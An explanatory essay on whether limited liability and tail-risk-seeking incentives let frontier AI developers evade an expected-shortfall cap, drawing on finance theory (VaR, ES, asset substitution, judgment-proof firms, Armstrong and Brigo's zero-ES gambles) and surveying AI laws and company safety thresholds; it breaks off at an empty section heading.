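# Can limited liability defeat an expected-shortfall cap on frontier AI developers?

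## Expected shortfall, limited liability and asset substitution

Expected shortfall (ES) measures financial risk as the average loss over the worst few percent of outcomes. Bank regulators use it to decide how much capital a bank must hold against its trading. An AI regulator could instead use it as a cap, forbidding frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, to take on any project whose ES exceeds a fixed limit. Whether such a cap would work depends partly on how much a developer's owners could lose. Under limited liability, they can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does. Economists have argued since the 1970s that owners in this position may choose a gamble over a safer project that is worth more.

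### Value at risk and expected shortfall

ES grew out of an older measure, value at risk (VaR). Both use a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities and a tail level p, the share of outcomes counted as the worst. Suppose a project has 100 equally likely outcomes and p is 5%.

| Outcomes out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|
| 90 | gain of 10 |
| 6 | loss of 20 |
| 3 | loss of 50 |
| 1 | loss of 400 |

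The worst five outcomes are the loss of 400, the three losses of 50 and one of the losses of 20. VaR is the smallest of these five losses, which is 20. It is the loss that the project exceeds only with probability p (here 4%, slightly less than p, because the outcomes are discrete). ES is the average of the same five losses: (400 + 3 × 50 + 20) / 5 = 114. If the worst outcome were a loss of 4,000 instead of 400, VaR would still be 20, but ES would rise to 834.

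Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe the difference as one between two questions about the worst cases. VaR answers "what is the minimum loss?" and ES answers "what is the expected loss?", and they find it strange that finance had settled on the minimum. They also correct a common shorthand, that ES is the average of all losses at least as large as VaR. In the table ten outcomes fit that description, and their average is 67. But ten outcomes are 10% of the total, twice the tail level. The exact definition counts only as many of the borderline outcomes as fit into the share p. If X is the profit, with losses as negative numbers, and F⁻¹(s) is the result that marks off the worst share s of outcomes, then

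ES(X) = −(1/p) ∫₀ᵖ F⁻¹(s) ds.

The integral adds up the results in the worst share p, and dividing by p gives their average. Expected shortfall is also called conditional value at risk.

The two measures differ most on projects that nearly always earn a little and very occasionally lose a great deal, such as selling insurance against a rare disaster. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, point out that if the disaster has a probability below 5%, the seller's VaR at 5% is negative, as though there were no risk to worry about. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes, and the seller earns 1 in each of 99 and loses 1,000 in the other. VaR is −1, but ES, which averages the five worst outcomes, is (1,000 − 4) / 5, or 199.2. Such a project is a tail gamble, and a regulator who fears catastrophe needs to be able to detect it.

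ES does count the disaster, provided that the model includes it with roughly the right probability. VaR and ES both need the same model of what could happen and how often. Acerbi and colleagues warn that a VaR of 100 euros may really be 100 give or take 10,000, and the same caution applies to ES.

### Coherence, and why bank regulators changed measures

A more formal argument for ES over VaR draws on *Coherent Measures of Risk*, in which Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that any sensible risk measure should have and called measures with all four "coherent".

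Monotonicity requires that a position that never does worse than another has no greater risk. Translation invariance requires that adding cash to a position lowers its risk by the same amount. Sub-additivity requires that the risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so diversification does not add risk. Positive homogeneity means that doubling a position doubles its measured risk.

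ES satisfies all four, but VaR fails sub-additivity. Acerbi and colleagues show the failure with two bonds whose issuers are such close rivals that they never default together. Each bond pays 70 with probability 3%, 90 with probability 2% and 100 otherwise, so its average value is 98.9. At a tail level of 5%, each bond has a VaR of 8.9, because the best payment in its worst 5% of cases is 90, which is 8.9 below the average. The two bonds together have a 6% chance of paying only 170, so the pair has a VaR of 27.8, well above the 17.8 obtained by adding their separate VaRs. An investor guided by VaR would conclude that spreading money over both bonds is dangerous. The ES is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, well below the sum of 41.8, so spreading the money lowers the risk, as one would expect.

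Opinions differ on how seriously to take the axioms. Acerbi and Tasche hold that a measure that breaks even one is not a measure of risk at all. One objection to sub-additivity is that joining two things sometimes creates a danger that neither had alone, as when a merger of two banks lets one bank's failure spread to the other. Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, blame positive homogeneity for the failure of ES limits against investors with limited liability, though it looks like the most harmless of the four axioms, little more than a choice of units.

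Bank regulators had a more practical reason to switch. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from most large economies agree on common standards, had let banks use VaR to calculate the capital they needed for their trading, but that capital proved too small in the financial crisis. The committee proposed replacing VaR with ES in May 2012, and its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) confirmed the plan, with ES at the 97.5% level (a tail level p of 2.5%). The review lists an "inability to capture 'tail risk'" among VaR's weaknesses and adds that the VaR rules had given banks an incentive to take on such risk. As the first example suggests, a bank that moves its losses beyond the VaR threshold, making them rarer and larger, needs no extra capital for them. The committee published the final standards in January 2016.

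Banks had already exploited a weakness in one risk measure, and regulators replaced it with ES, which doesn't have that weakness. An ES cap on AI developers would use the better measure, but a cap alone would not change the owners' stake. Under the banking rule, a bank with a larger ES must fund more of its trading with its owners' money, which gives the owners more to lose.

### Limited liability and asset substitution

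When a company cannot pay all it owes, its creditors divide its assets. The owners receive nothing, but they do not have to cover the shortfall themselves. If x is the company's assets minus what it owes, the owners' payoff is max(x, 0), which is zero whether the shortfall is 1 or a billion.

There is good reason for limited liability. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, observe that without it every shareholder of a large company would have to monitor both the company's debts and the other shareholders' ability to pay their part. It is probably cheaper for the company to pay its lenders somewhat higher interest to carry the risk. But they stress that somebody still carries it. Limited liability moves the risk of failure from owners to creditors without changing its size, at least as long as the company goes on doing what it did before.

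The company may well do something else. Imagine a firm that owes its creditors 100 and must choose between two projects that cost the same. (The numbers are invented; the logic is Jensen and Meckling's.)

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 110 for certain | 160 or 40, with equal chance |
| Average payment | 110 | 100 |
| Creditors' average share | 100 | 70 |
| Owners' average share | 10 | 30 |

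With the risky project, the owners keep 60 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 30. The creditors receive their full 100 half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 70. The risky project is worth 10 less in total than the safe one, but the owners prefer it because they gain 20 while the creditors lose 30. Replacing a safer project with a riskier one because other people bear part of the losses is called asset substitution, or risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling show that the owners' gain equals the creditors' loss minus the fall in the firm's total value, here 30 − 10. The owners therefore benefit from reducing the firm's value whenever the creditors' loss is larger than that reduction.

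They also describe the owners' position as a call option, a right to buy something at a price fixed in advance. The owners can buy the firm back from its lenders by repaying the debt, and they decline if the firm turns out to be worth less than the debt. Options gain value when the range of possible results widens, because the holder gains from good results and can decline to buy after bad ones. Their simpler comparison is a poker player who bets with borrowed money and has only a very small stake of his own.

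Lenders can work this out too. If they expect the risky project, they will lend only 70 for a promise of 100 (ignoring interest and any dislike of risk). The owner then has 70 from the loan and an average of 30 from the project, or 100 in all. If the lenders could have counted on the safe project, the owner would have had 100 from the loan and 10 from the project, or 110. The owner bears the loss of 10, and so has reason to look for a way to commit to the safe project. Loan agreements therefore contain covenants, clauses that restrict dividends or further borrowing, and firms pay for outside audits that reassure their lenders. These devices are imperfect. Jensen and Meckling think that a covenant that fully protected lenders would have to cover almost everything the firm does, to the point where the lenders would be running it. They also disagree with the economists Eugene Fama and Merton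 Miller, who had thought such conflicts "probably unimportant" in practice. Jensen and Meckling consider that an empirical question.

### From creditors to accident victims

Unlike lenders, people who live downwind of a chemical plant do not choose to deal with the firm that owns it, and an accident can leave them with a claim far larger than the firm's assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies this case. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages it legally owes, and such a party treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 is in the same position whether they cause $30,000 or $100,000 of harm. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

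In a slightly changed version of the earlier example, a firm has assets of 50 and no debt. It can run a careful project that earns 10 for certain, or a hasty one that earns 30 but has a 1% chance of an accident that does 5,000 of harm to bystanders. The careful project leaves the owners with 60. The hasty one leaves them with 80 in 99 cases out of 100 and nothing in the other, an average of 79.2, so they choose it. But the hasty project also does an average of 50 in harm. Counting that harm, it loses 20 on average, while the careful project gains 10. After an accident, the victims can collect only the firm's 80, and the other 4,920 goes uncompensated.

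Being judgment-proof also weakens a firm's motive to take precautions. Suppose the firm could halve the chance of an accident by spending 10. This would spare bystanders an average harm of 25, so it is worth doing. But it would spare the owners only a half-percent chance of losing their 80, which is worth about 0.4 to them, so they will not spend the 10. In Shavell's model, care that costs x lowers the probability of an accident to q(x), an accident does harm h, and the firm has assets y smaller than h. The socially best level of care minimises x + q(x)h. A risk-neutral firm that is strictly liable (it must pay whenever it causes harm) instead minimises x + q(x)y. The poorer the firm is relative to the harm, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none.

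The result is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that has taken the care the law requires owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. A firm with assets somewhat below the possible harm will therefore still take proper care under negligence. If its assets are low enough, it will take too little care under either rule.

Victims lack the lenders' power to respond. They set no interest rate and sign no contract that could include a covenant. In Jensen and Meckling's account, the forces that return the cost of a reckless project to the owner all depend on a bargain made beforehand, and a firm makes no such bargain with the strangers it may injure. Voluntary insurance does not solve this problem either. Shavell explains that if the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover against a liability of $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for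 losses he would never have had to bear. A risk-neutral injurer therefore buys no cover, and a risk-averse one buys none if his assets are low enough. This is one reason why the law sometimes makes insurance compulsory or requires minimum assets, remedies that Shavell later examines in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005).

Trout (2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout describes judgment-proofness as a cap on a firm's downside risk and lists it with other distortions that might lead AI developers to take too little care. Another is the expectation of a government rescue, which has much the same effect on the firm's own calculation.

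### S-shaped utility

Economists usually describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which assigns a number u(x) to every gain or loss x. The actor picks the option with the highest average utility. A cautious person's utility function is concave, meaning that each further unit of gain adds less utility than the one before, and each further unit of loss subtracts more. Such a person would rather lose 100 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing 10,000.

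The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often choose the other way when all the options are losses. The function that fits their findings is S-shaped. It is concave for gains and convex for losses, so that each further unit of loss hurts less than the last, and it has a kink at zero, with losses weighing more than gains of the same size. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, give the standard formula:

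u(x) = x^γ for gains, and u(x) = −λ(−x)^γ for losses,

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and λ is positive. Take γ = ½ and λ = 2. A loss of 100 has a utility of −20 and a loss of 10,000 has a utility of −200, so a loss a hundred times as large is only ten times as bad. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 then counts as −2, and this person much prefers it to a certain loss of 100.

Armstrong and Brigo argue that this description doesn't require irrationality, so it can fit a company even if its board and shareholders are more calculating than the subjects of psychology experiments. A trader at a bank cares about his pay, and however much the bank loses, he can lose only his job and perhaps his reputation. The same reasoning applies to a company with limited liability that gambles with other people's money. A graph of the trader's utility against the bank's profits, or of the owners' payoff against the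 company's profits, therefore flattens out on the left, where losses are large.

In Kahneman and Tversky's curve, a larger loss is always somewhat worse, but once a company is ruined, further losses are no worse for its owners. The payoff max(x, 0) is also a straight line for gains, where the S-shaped curve bends. These differences matter little here, because Armstrong and Brigo need only the loss side. They call a utility function risk-seeking in the left tail if, beyond some size of loss, the dislike of a loss L stays below c·L^η, for some positive c and some η between 0 and 1. This means that dislike grows less than in proportion to the loss, or stops growing. An actor with such a function is a tail-risk seeker. The S-shaped formula meets this condition when γ is below 1, and the limited-liability payoff always meets it because it has a floor.

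### The question

A regulatory cap on ES seems an obvious remedy for the firm with the hasty project. At a tail level of 1%, the ES of the harm the project might do to bystanders is 5,000, so a cap of 1,000 would make the project illegal, whatever the owners prefer.

The owners, however, would be just as happy with any other project that passes the cap and pays as well in the likely outcomes. They do not mind how terrible its accidents are, since they can lose only what the firm has. Armstrong and Brigo prove that in many standard models of financial markets, a tail-risk seeker can do just as well with an ES limit as without one. Their theorems are about investors who can buy almost any pattern of gains and losses at a market price, whereas an AI developer has a different set of choices. If its owners' payoff has the same floor, does the developer lose anything when a regulator caps its ES?

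## What a cap on an AI developer's risk would measure

No government or AI developer appears to have adopted an ES cap as of December 2026. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives formulas for VaR and ES as summaries of the losses an AI system might cause, and the review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions both measures, but neither work proposes a legal limit on ES. Such a limit would need a scale of harm, a probability for each amount of harm, and an authority able to stop a project whose ES is too high. Existing rules and proposals have only some of these parts.

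### Laws that define a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *California SB 53* (2025), sets a numerical threshold for harm but not for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same figures. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that amendments bringing the RAISE Act closer to California's law take effect on January 1, 2027.

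Neither law limits how probable such an event may be. According to another law firm, Davis Polk, both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation in California, and in New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California fines a developer for departing from its own framework, so a developer that sets a lenient threshold and keeps to it pays no fine.

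The European Union comes closer to asking for the right information. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A code of practice under the act calls on developers of these models to estimate the risk, compare it with acceptance criteria and leave a safety margin. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the estimate may be a probability distribution, from which a regulator could calculate ES. But the code also accepts a table of probabilities against damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate". It calls for "state of the art" methods, but in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no agreement on what those are.

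### Company thresholds

Some developers had their own safety policies by 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to name the thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable without adequate precautions (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Most of the thresholds they have published since concern what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, for instance, covers a model that can automate entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A model that reaches that threshold needs stronger safeguards.

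Capability is only a proxy for risk. The harm a capable model does also depends on who can use it, how many of them want to attack something, and how well the targets defend themselves. A regulator can't infer from a capability threshold what chance of catastrophe the company accepts.

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, looked for such a statement in the frameworks of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none scored above 10% on that criterion.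 OpenAI and xAI specify how severe a harm must be, but not how likely it may be. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and xAI has a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack.

These scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They are also partly out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic on a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, a firm that had adopted an expected-shortfall cap for itself would have had to state this kind of tolerance.

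Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to such a cap. Its cybersecurity threshold covers a model that helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm can be calculated, but the company gives no figure for "severe".

### Putting numbers on expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to supply the missing figures. Their paper, from July 2026, translates the companies' thresholds into a common unit. For each way of misusing a model, the expected harm in a year is

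E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempted attacks, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm of a success. They work this out with and without AI, and the difference is the harm due to AI. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of some kind a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victims $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, it rises to $300 million, of which $200 million is due to the model. A further multiplier adjusts for how the developer releases the model, since a model that anyone can download reaches more criminals than one that only vetted customers can use.

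For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add roughly $68 billion. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, the developer would have to limit criminals to about 1.5% of the access that public release would give them. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and present the results as an illustration.

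The comparison is loose because the $1 billion, which comes from SB 53, is for damage from a single incident, while the $68 billion is a total for the year. Nearly three-quarters of that total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which cause damage through a very large number of small crimes. Only about $18 billion comes from the more sophisticated attacks that people usually have in mind when they worry about catastrophe.

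Anterola and colleagues propose a capability test, rather than a limit in dollars, as their minimum standard for cybersecurity. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. The dollar estimate helps explain why that ability matters, but they say the test would be justified without it. They propose no usable limit for biological weapons, because successful sophisticated attacks are too rare to calibrate the formula. They also point out that no existing body could enforce a standard shared by all companies.

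A limit on ES would need more than an average. It would need the whole range of possible harm, with probabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for estimating one:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the risk, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every stage of an attack, and the damage if it succeeds.
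3. Estimate these quantities for a world with little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on a test of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and collects the results.

The result is a statement such as "there is an X% chance that cyberattacks will do more than $Y of damage this year". Murray and colleagues have tried the method mainly on cyberattacks. The first step is difficult because nobody can list all the ways frontier AI might cause a disaster. To address this, *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes alternating between inventing plausible catastrophes and assigning losses and probabilities to them.

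### Buffers on the model of bank capital

A different proposal borrows directly from the Basel rules for banks. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) suggests that developers should have to take more precautions as their models become more dangerous, much as banks need more capital for riskier assets. Mehta's main measure is called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

ECAR = C × A × R.

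C is the computation used to train the model. A (autonomy) and R (reach) range from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed systems, respectively. Two further scores measure the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure.

Despite its name, ECAR has little in common with value at risk. It includes no losses or probabilities, so nobody could derive an ES from it. A fixed cap on ECAR would also work poorly, because A and R are relative. If a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, the leader's A falls from 1 to 0.5 and its ECAR halves, though the leader is as dangerous as before. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, which suits deciding who needs the most scrutiny.

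The buffers also differ from a bank's, which are made of capital. They consist of extra testing, independent audits, restrictions on a model's access to networks and tools, and slower deployment. These measures may well prevent accidents, but they don't give the owners more to lose, as extra capital would. Mehta proposes them as a voluntary pilot for models that developers use internally, and they might later become legal requirements.

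### How expected shortfall differs from the alternatives

A regulator could use a simpler limit by capping either expected harm, which Anterola and colleagues estimate, or the probability of a disaster, as regulators do in other industries. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American rule for aircraft, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable.

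Consider three AI projects, with invented numbers, and a tail level of 1%.

| Harm to outsiders in a year | Expected harm | Chance of more than $1 billion | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $0.1 billion for certain | $0.1 billion | 0 | $0.1 billion |
| B: 1% chance of $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| C: 0.1% chance of $100 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |

A limit on expected harm treats A, B and C alike. A rule that allows at most a 0.5% chance of more than $1 billion in harm would ban B but allow C, whose disaster is ten times as large. An expected-shortfall cap of $5 billion would ban B and C and allow A.

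A probability limit is in effect a cap on VaR. A 0.5% limit on the probability that harm exceeds $1 billion is the same as a $1 billion cap on VaR at 0.5%. It therefore shares VaR's weakness, which is that the size of a loss beyond the threshold makes no difference. This matters less for aircraft, because the number of people a crash can kill is limited. Jackson and colleagues observe that aviation and nuclear engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails, and that nobody can yet do this for frontier AI.

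When all of a project's harm falls within the worst 1% of outcomes, as in B and C, ES is the expected harm divided by 1%. For a project whose only danger is a rare disaster, an ES cap of $5 billion is therefore the same rule as a $50 million limit on expected harm. The two rules differ on routine harm, such as A's, which ES does not magnify. Like expected harm, ES can be low even when the possible damage is enormous. A one-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion in damage has an ES of only $1 billion and would pass the cap. A regulator who finds that unacceptable needs a measure that penalises very large losses more heavily.

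B also shows how a regulator could misuse a simulation like that of Murray and colleagues. Suppose the experts agree exactly on a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage. If each run of the simulation multiplies the probability by the damage, every run gives $0.1 billion, and so does the average of the worst 1% of runs. That average reflects the experts' uncertainty about expected annual damage, and here they have none. The ES of the harm itself is $10 billion. To calculate it, the simulation must also draw at random whether the attack happens in each run.

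### What else the rule would have to specify

Besides the tail level and the limit, a regulator would have to decide whether profits can offset harm. Banks calculate ES from profit and loss together, and an AI regulator could do the same with a net cap. A gross-harm cap would count only the harm to outsiders. The hasty project in the earlier example earns 30 and has a 1% chance of doing 5,000 of harm. At a tail level of 5%, its ES is 1,000 gross and 970 net. If it earned 500 instead, its gross ES would still be 1,000, but its net ES would fall to 500 even though outsiders would be in just as much danger. Later sections argue that much of the dispute over whether a cap can work depends on this choice.

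Anterola and colleagues also describe their figures as gross, but because they leave out the benefits of AI for defence against cyberattacks, not the developer's profits. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the harm from phishing and other common crimes, their $68 billion would fall to about $31 billion. They do subtract the harm that would happen without AI. Companies sometimes go further and subtract what their competitors' models already make possible. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when everyone measures risk this way, the total can rise without anyone noticing.

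A gross-harm cap also needs either a single unit of harm or a separate cap for each kind of harm. SB 53 can treat 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage as alternatives, but averaging over the worst outcomes in a single unit requires putting a dollar value on deaths and injuries.

The cap could apply to each model or to the whole firm. Companies set thresholds for models, usually for one type of danger at a time, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they rarely explain how they would add the dangers up. Mehta calculates ECAR for each model but would hold the most important firms to stricter standards across everything they do. With ES, the choice between a model cap and a firm cap can make a large difference. Suppose a regulator caps each model at $10 billion and a firm has ten models like project C. Each model passes, but the firm's ES is $100 billion whether the ten disasters always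 happen together (a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion of harm) or never do (a 1% chance of $100 billion). Diversification starts to reduce the firm's ES only when the combined probability of the disasters exceeds the tail level.

Checking a model's risk once, before release, would be simplest, but the risk changes afterwards as the model gains users, tools and access to other systems. Mehta would recalculate ECAR whenever a model's reach changes, and would never let R fall to zero for a highly capable model, even one shut off from the outside world. Companies differ widely in how often they test. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for tying its tests both to fixed intervals and to increases in computation, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Continuous checks could also change what a developer gains by gambling, which is one of the proposed repairs to an ES cap.

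Finally, someone has to estimate the probabilities. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely leave developers to assess their own risk. A developer knows its model best but also benefits from a low estimate. Banks had the same conflict of interest when they calculated their own risk weights, and Mehta recounts that they chose assumptions that made them look safer. The Basel Committee responded with a floor that stops a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. Mehta proposes similar protection for ECAR, with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's figure and the standard one, and outside audits. A standard formula would be much harder to write for an ES cap, which would need estimates of events that have never happened. Raman and colleagues expect estimates for rare catastrophes to give a very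 broad range rather than a clear line.

Armstrong and Brigo's theorems concern one combination of these choices. Their cap is net, covers an investor's whole position, and applies once, using probabilities that the investor and the regulator agree on.

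## The case that the cap fails

Under those conditions, a tail-risk seeker can choose a position whose likely gains offset its rare disastrous loss when ES is calculated, and then make the position as large as he likes. Armstrong and Brigo proved this in 2017 for complete markets, where traders can buy any pattern of gains and losses, and in 2020 they worked out which other markets have the same problem.

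### A gamble with zero expected shortfall

Suppose the tail level p is 1%, and a trader holds a position that gains b with probability 99.9% and loses 9b with probability 0.1%. The disaster takes up a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes. In the other nine-tenths, the trader gains b as usual. The ES is therefore

(0.1% × 9b − 0.9% × b) / 1% = 0.

The trader risks $9 million if b is $1 million and $9 billion if b is $1 billion, but the ES is zero in both cases. Lowering the limit would achieve nothing, because even a limit of zero permits this position at any size.

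ES does depend on how bad the disaster is. If the loss were 10b, the ES would be 0.1b, and the trader would eventually reach the limit as he enlarged the position. He avoids this by keeping the loss to nine times the gain. For positions like this one, the limit restricts the ratio of loss to gain but not the size of the loss.

Rarer disasters allow a higher ratio of loss to gain. If the disaster has probability d, smaller than p, the ES is zero when the loss is (p/d − 1) times the likely gain b. The table shows three such positions, each with a likely gain of 100. The trader's utility follows the S-shaped formula with γ = ½ and λ = 2, so a certain gain of 100 has a utility of 10.

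| Chance of disaster | Loss | ES at 1% | Trader's average utility | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 0 | 9.93 | 810 |
| 0.01% | 9,900 | 0 | 9.98 | 9,801 |
| 0.001% | 99,900 | 0 | 9.99 | 99,800 |

As the disaster becomes rarer and larger, the trader's utility approaches 10, which is what the gain would be worth to him without any risk. From the first row to the second, the loss grows elevenfold, but he dislikes it only about three times as much, and it is a tenth as likely. The last column is for someone whose dislike of a loss grows with its square, as a cautious regulator's might, and who finds each position roughly ten times worse than the one before.

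The general proof takes only a few more steps. A tail-risk seeker's dislike of a large loss L is less than c·L^η, with η below 1. The loss here is smaller than pb/d, so the possibility of disaster lowers his average utility by at most

d × c × (pb/d)^η = c(pb)^η × d^(1−η).

Because 1 − η is positive, this approaches zero as d approaches zero. The trader can therefore get as close as he likes to the utility of having b for certain. Since b can be any amount, the cap does not lower the highest utility he can reach. If the regulator sets a limit R above zero, the argument is the same, except that the cap allows a loss of (pR + (p − d)b)/d.

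Armstrong and Brigo also calculate what happens to a regulator whose dislike of a loss grows faster than the loss itself, even if only slightly faster, such as with the loss to the power 1.01. In the standard model of option prices, if the trader's utility has no upper limit, the regulator's average utility falls without limit as the trader's rises. Armstrong and Brigo expect that positions that are infinitely bad in theory would be only very bad in real markets.

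No position with an ES of zero loses money on average, because ES is never smaller than the average loss. With b at $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $9 billion, the average profit is $990 million. A regulator who cared only about total gains and losses, and not who received them, might have no objection. But if the trader keeps the gains and other people bear the loss, those people lose $9 million on average and get nothing in return. If the trader makes the position a thousand times larger, the other people face a 0.1% chance of losing $9 trillion, and the ES is still zero.

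Armstrong and Brigo cite earlier evidence that a limit on a risk measure could make the worst losses worse. In a 2001 paper, Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro considered ordinary, cautious investors under a VaR limit. These investors accept larger losses in the very worst outcomes to reduce their losses in moderately bad ones.

### What the gamble costs

A bet that wins 999 times out of 1,000 is normally expensive. The trader can hold an unlimited amount of it only if it costs him nothing, which depends on how the market prices the disaster.

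Financial economists often describe asset prices using a set of probabilities under which each asset's price equals its average payment (ignoring interest). These market probabilities usually differ from the real ones. People will pay more than the average loss to insure a house against fire, and investors do the same for protection against a crash, so the market probabilities overstate the chance of bad outcomes.

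Suppose the market prices the 0.1% disaster as if its probability were 10%, which is 100 times the real probability. The position then costs 0.9 × b − 0.1 × 9b, which is zero. For the rarer disasters in the table, the position also costs nothing at that ratio, when the market prices the 0.01% disaster at 1% and the 0.001% disaster at 0.1%. In general, if the tail level is p and the market multiplies the real probability of the disaster by r, the position costs b × (1 − p × r). It is free when r is 1/p, which is 100 for a tail level of 1%, and when r is higher the trader receives money for taking it.

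Armstrong and Brigo turned this into an exact condition in 2020. It applies to complete markets. If ℙ stands for the real probabilities and ℚ for the market's, then a free position with no ES and a chance of profit exists if and only if

ℙ(dℚ/dℙ ≥ 1/p) > 0.

The fraction dℚ/dℙ is the ratio r for each outcome. The condition is that some outcomes, however rare, have a market probability at least 1/p times their real probability. If so, the trader can sell insurance against those outcomes.

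More complicated positions don't work either when the condition fails, though this is less obvious. To prove it, Armstrong and Brigo take any position with an ES of zero and replace it with one that has only two possible results, a fixed gain and a fixed loss, with the loss in the outcomes that the market overprices most. The new position has the same ES and costs no more than the old one. So if every two-result position with an ES of zero costs money, every other position with an ES of zero does too, apart from holding nothing.

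Herdegen and Khan (2021), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, independently found a matching condition for markets with a limited choice of assets, where several sets of probabilities may fit the same prices. An ES limit works in these markets if at least one of those sets keeps the ratio safely below 1/p for every outcome.

In the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, the overpricing ratio grows without limit as the share price approaches zero, as long as the share's expected return is above the interest rate. The model therefore always includes crashes that are overpriced a hundredfold, and for any tail level, some crash is overpriced enough for the ES limit to fail. Armstrong and Brigo give a short proof for this model in *Rogue traders versus value-at-risk and expected shortfall*. The trader needs only a bank account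 and a digital option, which pays one fixed amount if the share price ends above a chosen level and another if it ends below.

The proof is correct, but it is less alarming in practice because it can require a bet that nobody could make. Suppose a share has an expected return 8 percentage points above the interest rate and a volatility of 20% a year. Over one year, the model overprices a crash a hundredfold only if the crash has a real probability below one in 10³⁰. A bet against that crash would have to risk more than 10²⁸ dollars for each dollar of likely gain to cost nothing and have no ES at a tail level of 1%. The practical question is whether real markets overprice less rare disasters a hundredfold.

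### ρ-arbitrage and positive homogeneity

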